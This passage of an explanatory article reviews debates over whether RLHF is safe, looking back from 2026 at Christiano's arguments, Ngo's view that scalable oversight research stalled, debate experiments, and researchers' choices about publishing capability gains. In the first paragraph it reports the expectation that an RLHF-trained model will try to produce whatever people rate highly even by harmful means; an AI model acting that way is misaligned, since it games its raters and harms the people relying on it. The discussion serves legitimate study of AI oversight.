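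A related objection is that RLHF is less safe than leaving a model to predict text. One commenter argued that a pretrained model at least reflects the world its training data came from, while making it more polite may change its other behaviour in unpredictable ways. Christiano answered that supervised fine-tuning causes almost all of those changes too, and asked for evidence that they are dangerous. He agreed that a model trained with RLHF will probably try to produce whatever people rate highly, even by harmful means. He suspected that the difference in danger between equally useful models was small and that only experiments could settle the question.

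### Looking back in 2026

Christiano's defence depended partly on RLHF being a first step towards better methods of oversight. Ngo writes that, to a first approximation, those methods never followed. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and says neither got very far. In his view, Anthropic gave more and more of the judging to AI systems instead of finding a reliable way for people to check them.

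That verdict is too harsh on the research, since Google DeepMind reported in 2026 that training with debate kept a judge reliable for longer. It is more accurate about what companies use. In the nine years since the first RLHF paper, no laboratory has shown that debate or amplification can supervise a frontier model on questions that people can't judge.

Ngo does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He thinks nobody can reliably calculate such large effects, and that this is a reason to distrust researchers who justify a risky project by its expected consequences. He admits that his own reasons for joining OpenAI included money and prestige.

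When Irving explained why he joined the UK's AI Security Institute, he wrote that safety work inside companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He thought the arguments that the benefits outweigh the risks were correct in many cases, but "found them uneasy to live in day to day".

Withholding research also has drawbacks. In a reply to Ngo, Jan Kulveit, who leads a small alignment research group, recalled that in early 2023 his colleagues had seen several easy ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to work through a problem. They chose not to publish these methods and worked on theory instead. The group got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money.
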